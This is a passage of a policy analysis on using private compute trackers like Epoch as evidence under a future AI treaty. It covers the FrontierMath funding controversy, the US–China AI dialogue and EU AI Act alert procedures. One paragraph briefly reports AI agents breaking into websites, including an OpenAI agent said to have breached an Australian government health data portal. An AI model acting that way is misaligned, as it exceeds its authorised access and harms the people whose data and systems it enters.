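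Epoch publishes its method and its mistakes, so an accused government can check a finding by buying a satellite image of the same data center and counting the cooling fans on its roof. The government would have more trouble rebutting a finding from SemiAnalysis, because only paying customers can see the company's model.

Epoch has chosen its targets less evenly, looking mostly at the United States, where permits are easiest to find. A treaty body relying on such trackers would therefore send more questions to open countries than to secretive ones. The United States could fairly complain that its companies were more exposed, and China could fairly complain that Americans had done the counting.

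Epoch was not appointed by the parties to any treaty, so they cannot order it to correct an entry. It also has no obligation to contact a company or government before publishing. An owner that disagrees can write to Epoch or publish its own figures, but Epoch does not have to answer. The best evidence of how Epoch responds to challenges comes from another of its projects.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

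FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch built to measure AI models' abilities. Epoch announced it in November 2024, and the press reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train their models on them. On 20 December, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored just over 25%. Other leading models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In the version of its paper dated the same day as OpenAI's presentation, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

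In January 2025 a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Citing the post, The Decoder reported that the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most believed only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could read both the questions and the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians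 that an AI company was paying, but Epoch acknowledged that many of them had not known.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open. He pointed to a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which would let Epoch check the company's results independently. But bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user who collected the statements, noted that Epoch's project lead then said this set did not exist yet. Epoch later wrote that it was still finalising a set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its score, it had access to a large share of the problems and their answers. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that the company would not train on them, and there is no public evidence that it trained on them.

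Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It kept OpenAI as a client, and OpenAI commissioned another set of even harder problems, this time openly.

FrontierMath is separate from the data-center database, and nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI influenced the database. But Epoch has taken money from a company it monitors, since it estimates how much computing OpenAI uses and for what. A rival government could ask whether Epoch is gentler with its clients, and the late disclosure makes that a reasonable question. The contract's worst feature was that it let OpenAI decide when the public would learn of the payment. A treaty body could refuse to treat a tracker's report as evidence if any funder could decide when its payments to the tracker were disclosed.

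The episode would cast less doubt on a finding about a building. Benchmark problems have to stay secret to be useful, so outsiders had to take Epoch's word that the test was sound, but anyone can check a published location. If the treaty body's own image shows a substation and rows of cooling units, it matters little who paid the people who first reported the site.

### What governments have accepted so far

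Governments already use tracker data for general purposes. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned, cites Epoch's estimates of how fast training compute is growing. But those estimates describe a worldwide trend and do not implicate any particular country, so the citation is weak evidence that the same governments would accept an estimate of what one country had built at one site.

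China's view of private trackers is harder to establish. In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His statement doesn't cover what evidence a system of governance should use, but it suggests that China would prefer any outside data to pass through a body in which it has a say.

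Guo was commenting on an agreement that Presidents Trump and Xi had reached the week before. Their governments will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

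None of these announced terms provides for evidence from outside the two governments. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks each country would first have to make its large AI companies report incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Neither step uses a tracker's findings. Either government could still raise a published finding in the talks, but the other would not have to answer it. An undeclared data center would not be an "incident", since neither country has promised to declare its data centers.

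People outside the AI companies may nevertheless be the first to see some incidents. Triolo thinks the most likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into websites in either country. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. In such cases the victim has its own evidence, regardless of what the developer reports.

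The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, does provide for outside checks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or choose a single testing method.

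An organisation like Epoch could presumably take on such an audit. It would work with the company it was judging, under terms they had both agreed, and report its findings to the company's directors. This arrangement would be much closer to the FrontierMath contract than to an inspection. The accord is also voluntary and concerns how models behave, so a tracker that found an unreported building could not invoke it.

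### Openings in European law

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and parts of it let outsiders start an official inquiry. It regulates companies instead of states, and their duties under it concern models, so an unreported data center would not breach it. The nearest equivalent is an unreported model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the earlier example. A tracker that estimates training compute, as Epoch does, could notice that a company had passed the threshold without reporting it.

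Article 90 of the EU's AI Act allows a scientific panel to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions, including the compute threshold, for the act's strictest duties. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for it, and it may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative.

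The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). A tracker's finding would have to pass through these steps:

1. A panel member reads the tracker's estimate and decides to prepare an alert, which members may do without being asked.
2. If at least three members want it, the panel's chair can ask for a hearing with outside experts, and the Commission publishes who took part and what they concluded.
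3. A simple majority of the members approves the alert, which takes 31 votes if every seat is filled.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. If it asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the information arrives.

If the AI Office acts, the Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, using independent experts if it wishes. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. According to the Future of Life Institute, it can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can first reply officially when the Commission demands documents, and the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer.

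Article 89 offers a second route, but only to downstream providers, which are companies that build products on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to give their names and explain how they qualify, and encourages them to send evidence. The developer can see the file when defending itself, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for the advertising industry. A small firm may hesitate to sign a complaint against a supplier it can't replace. After a complaint, the Commission has the same powers as after an alert.

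A tracker that builds no such product cannot use Article 89. The European Commission also runs a complaints tool open to any person or organisation, but it excludes complaints about developers' duties for their models. Article 85 may offer another route, according to the Future of Life Institute. It lets anyone complain to a national authority, which can then ask the Commission to use its powers. This depends on reading Article 85 as covering models as well as finished products, which the institute says still needs to be confirmed in practice. People who work with a developer have an easier route, because the Commission accepts anonymous reports from them.

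The European Commission's powers over AI model developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Anyone could see that the summaries were missing, so the Commission needed no secret evidence. An outside group could have compiled the same list, although there is no sign that one prompted the requests.

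The panel is also an example of how an official body can screen outside experts for conflicts of interest. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare anything that others could reasonably see as compromising them. A researcher whose institute sold benchmarks to OpenAI would at least have to declare the contract, and the Commission could have learned of it before the public did.

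Every EU member state also gets at least one seat on the panel if it has a qualified applicant, and four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or a few associated countries. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, argues that this may exclude the people who know most about advanced models, and that the panel needs evaluators who have tested them from outside the companies. Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament and wrote in a personal capacity. His objection would be stronger for a world treaty, because more governments would want a seat and a smaller share of them would have specialists to nominate.

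### The undeclared site under four designs

A future treaty could deal with a tracker's report on the 200-megawatt site in at least four ways.

| Design | Who checks the finding | How the accused state replies | What can follow | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure only | Journalists, other analysts, any interested government | In public, or not at all | Criticism, perhaps an inquiry by the state itself | Outsiders cannot tell whether the state declared the site |
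| Submission by a state | The government that submits it, then the other parties | Formally, to the treaty body | An inspection, if the parties approve one | No government is willing to accuse, or only a rival is |
| Intake by a secretariat | The treaty's own staff | Privately, by letter | Questions, a visit, a report to the parties | Staff ignore the report, or states distrust their choice |
| Designated monitor | The monitor, under an advisory group | By correcting the data, then formally | The parties have to consider it | Rivals cannot agree on a monitor, or stop paying for it |

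If public pressure were the only means of enforcement, the tracker could show that the building exists but probably not that the state had failed to declare it. Declarations would probably be confidential, since Krawec expects companies to be more willing to list their hardware in private. Pressure would work best on a state that cared about its reputation and could correct the problem quietly, as China did with CFC-11.

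If a government submits the finding, it can add its own intelligence and, provided the treaty lets the parties see one another's declarations, compare the site with what the accused state declared. But a government has to be willing to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They observe that when a suspected state has a great power as its patron, other states have historically not demanded challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of a violation. If the site belonged to an ally of the United States or China, smaller countries would have good reason to stay silent. If the site was in China and the United States submitted the finding, China would treat the tracker's work as an American accusation.

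Unlike the other two designs, a secretariat can check whether a reported site has been declared, because its staff hold the declarations. They could look up the coordinates on the first day. If the site was on file under a subsidiary's name, they could close the matter without the treaty body publicly accusing the state. Otherwise, they would order their own image of the site and write to the state. This method depends on governments trusting the staff to choose which reports to pursue, which the IAEA's member states argued about from 2012 to 2014. It also requires staff who understand the hardware. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

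An understaffed secretariat can easily leave a tracker's report unread. A fixed deadline like the AI Office's would help, because someone would have to record a decision to close the file. The secretariat could then report each year how many outside findings it received and how many it closed, without naming any state.

The fourth design would give a tracker an assigned role like TRAFFIC's in the ivory trade. The accused state could check the tracker's entry for the site before the parties saw it, and the parties would have to discuss the entry. If the tracker also received the declarations, it could itself compare them with its findings, but it would have to keep them secret and so could no longer publish everything it knew about a site. Choosing who fills the role would be the hardest part. China is unlikely to accept an American institute that has worked for OpenAI, and the United States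 is unlikely to accept a Chinese one. The parties could appoint a group with members from several countries, though its members might divide along national lines over any serious finding.

The designs also differ in speed, and public pressure has no set timetable. The 200-megawatt site could exceed the training limit in 24 days. A secretariat that took two weeks to decide whether a report deserved attention would have ten days left to write to the state, receive an answer and send someone. The test-ban treaty's six-day procedure is faster, but it leads to an inspection only if enough governments vote for one.

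All four designs would work much better if the tracker reported the site while it was under construction. Two weeks is short compared with the 20 months that Huawei's Horinger site took to open its first building, and the state could still correct its declaration before anyone had trained a model. If the tracker first notices the site when steam is rising from the cooling towers, none of the designs is likely to stop the training run. They could only establish afterwards that the building should have been on the list.

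### Would rivals accept it?

Krawec describes a public database of AI information as a "credible, independent layer of societal verification" outside governments. Trackers need nobody's permission, so they can start years before a treaty exists and would continue if one collapsed. They also give evidence to countries that have no reconnaissance satellites. Without trackers, these countries would have to rely on what the United States and China chose to tell them about any agreement between the two.

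Trackers can also act as a check on the treaty body. A secretariat afraid of offending a large contributor might ignore a building, but that is harder to do once a tracker has published the building's coordinates.

Sceptics can reply that rivals trust only what they collect themselves or control jointly. The history of arms control supports them, at least for agreements between two countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so neither government had to rely on newspapers or institutes for this information.

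The same data show that outsiders have had little protection. Ten treaty provisions forbid a state to interfere with another's national technical means, such as satellites, and seven forbid hiding things from those systems. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties and protect governments' own systems. A state that put a roof over its cooling units to hide them from commercial satellites would not clearly have broken such a rule. An AI treaty could extend the ban on deliberate concealment to commercial imagery, which would help trackers without giving them formal standing under the treaty.

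The historical pattern is weaker evidence about treaties with many members. In those treaties, 47% of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international organisation, against about 5% in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest this is because hundreds of countries cannot easily inspect one another, and because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They recommend a new inspectorate for AI that would monitor continuously, using sources such as data on electricity grids and chip exports. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. A tracker's report could be one of the readings, but the automatic trigger would give states an incentive to feed trackers false information about their rivals.

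The data also end in 2015, when few private groups could have counted a rival's missiles, let alone its computers. They therefore record choices governments made when they had few alternatives. But the US–China channel dates from 2026, when trackers were already publishing, and the two governments still announced an arrangement in which each receives information only from the other.

The sceptics are probably right that, in the last stage of a dispute between the two leading AI powers, neither is likely to accept a penalty or halt its own work because of a private group's analysis. Their case is weaker for the first stage, when the treaty body would only send a letter asking about a building. Once inspectors had visited, the state would be disputing their report rather than the tracker's. Before any treaty exists, American and Chinese researchers could narrow the gap between the two sides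 by using one published method to estimate the capacity of the same sites, such as Colossus 2 and Horinger. If their figures disagreed, each side could check how the other had interpreted what is visible on the roof.
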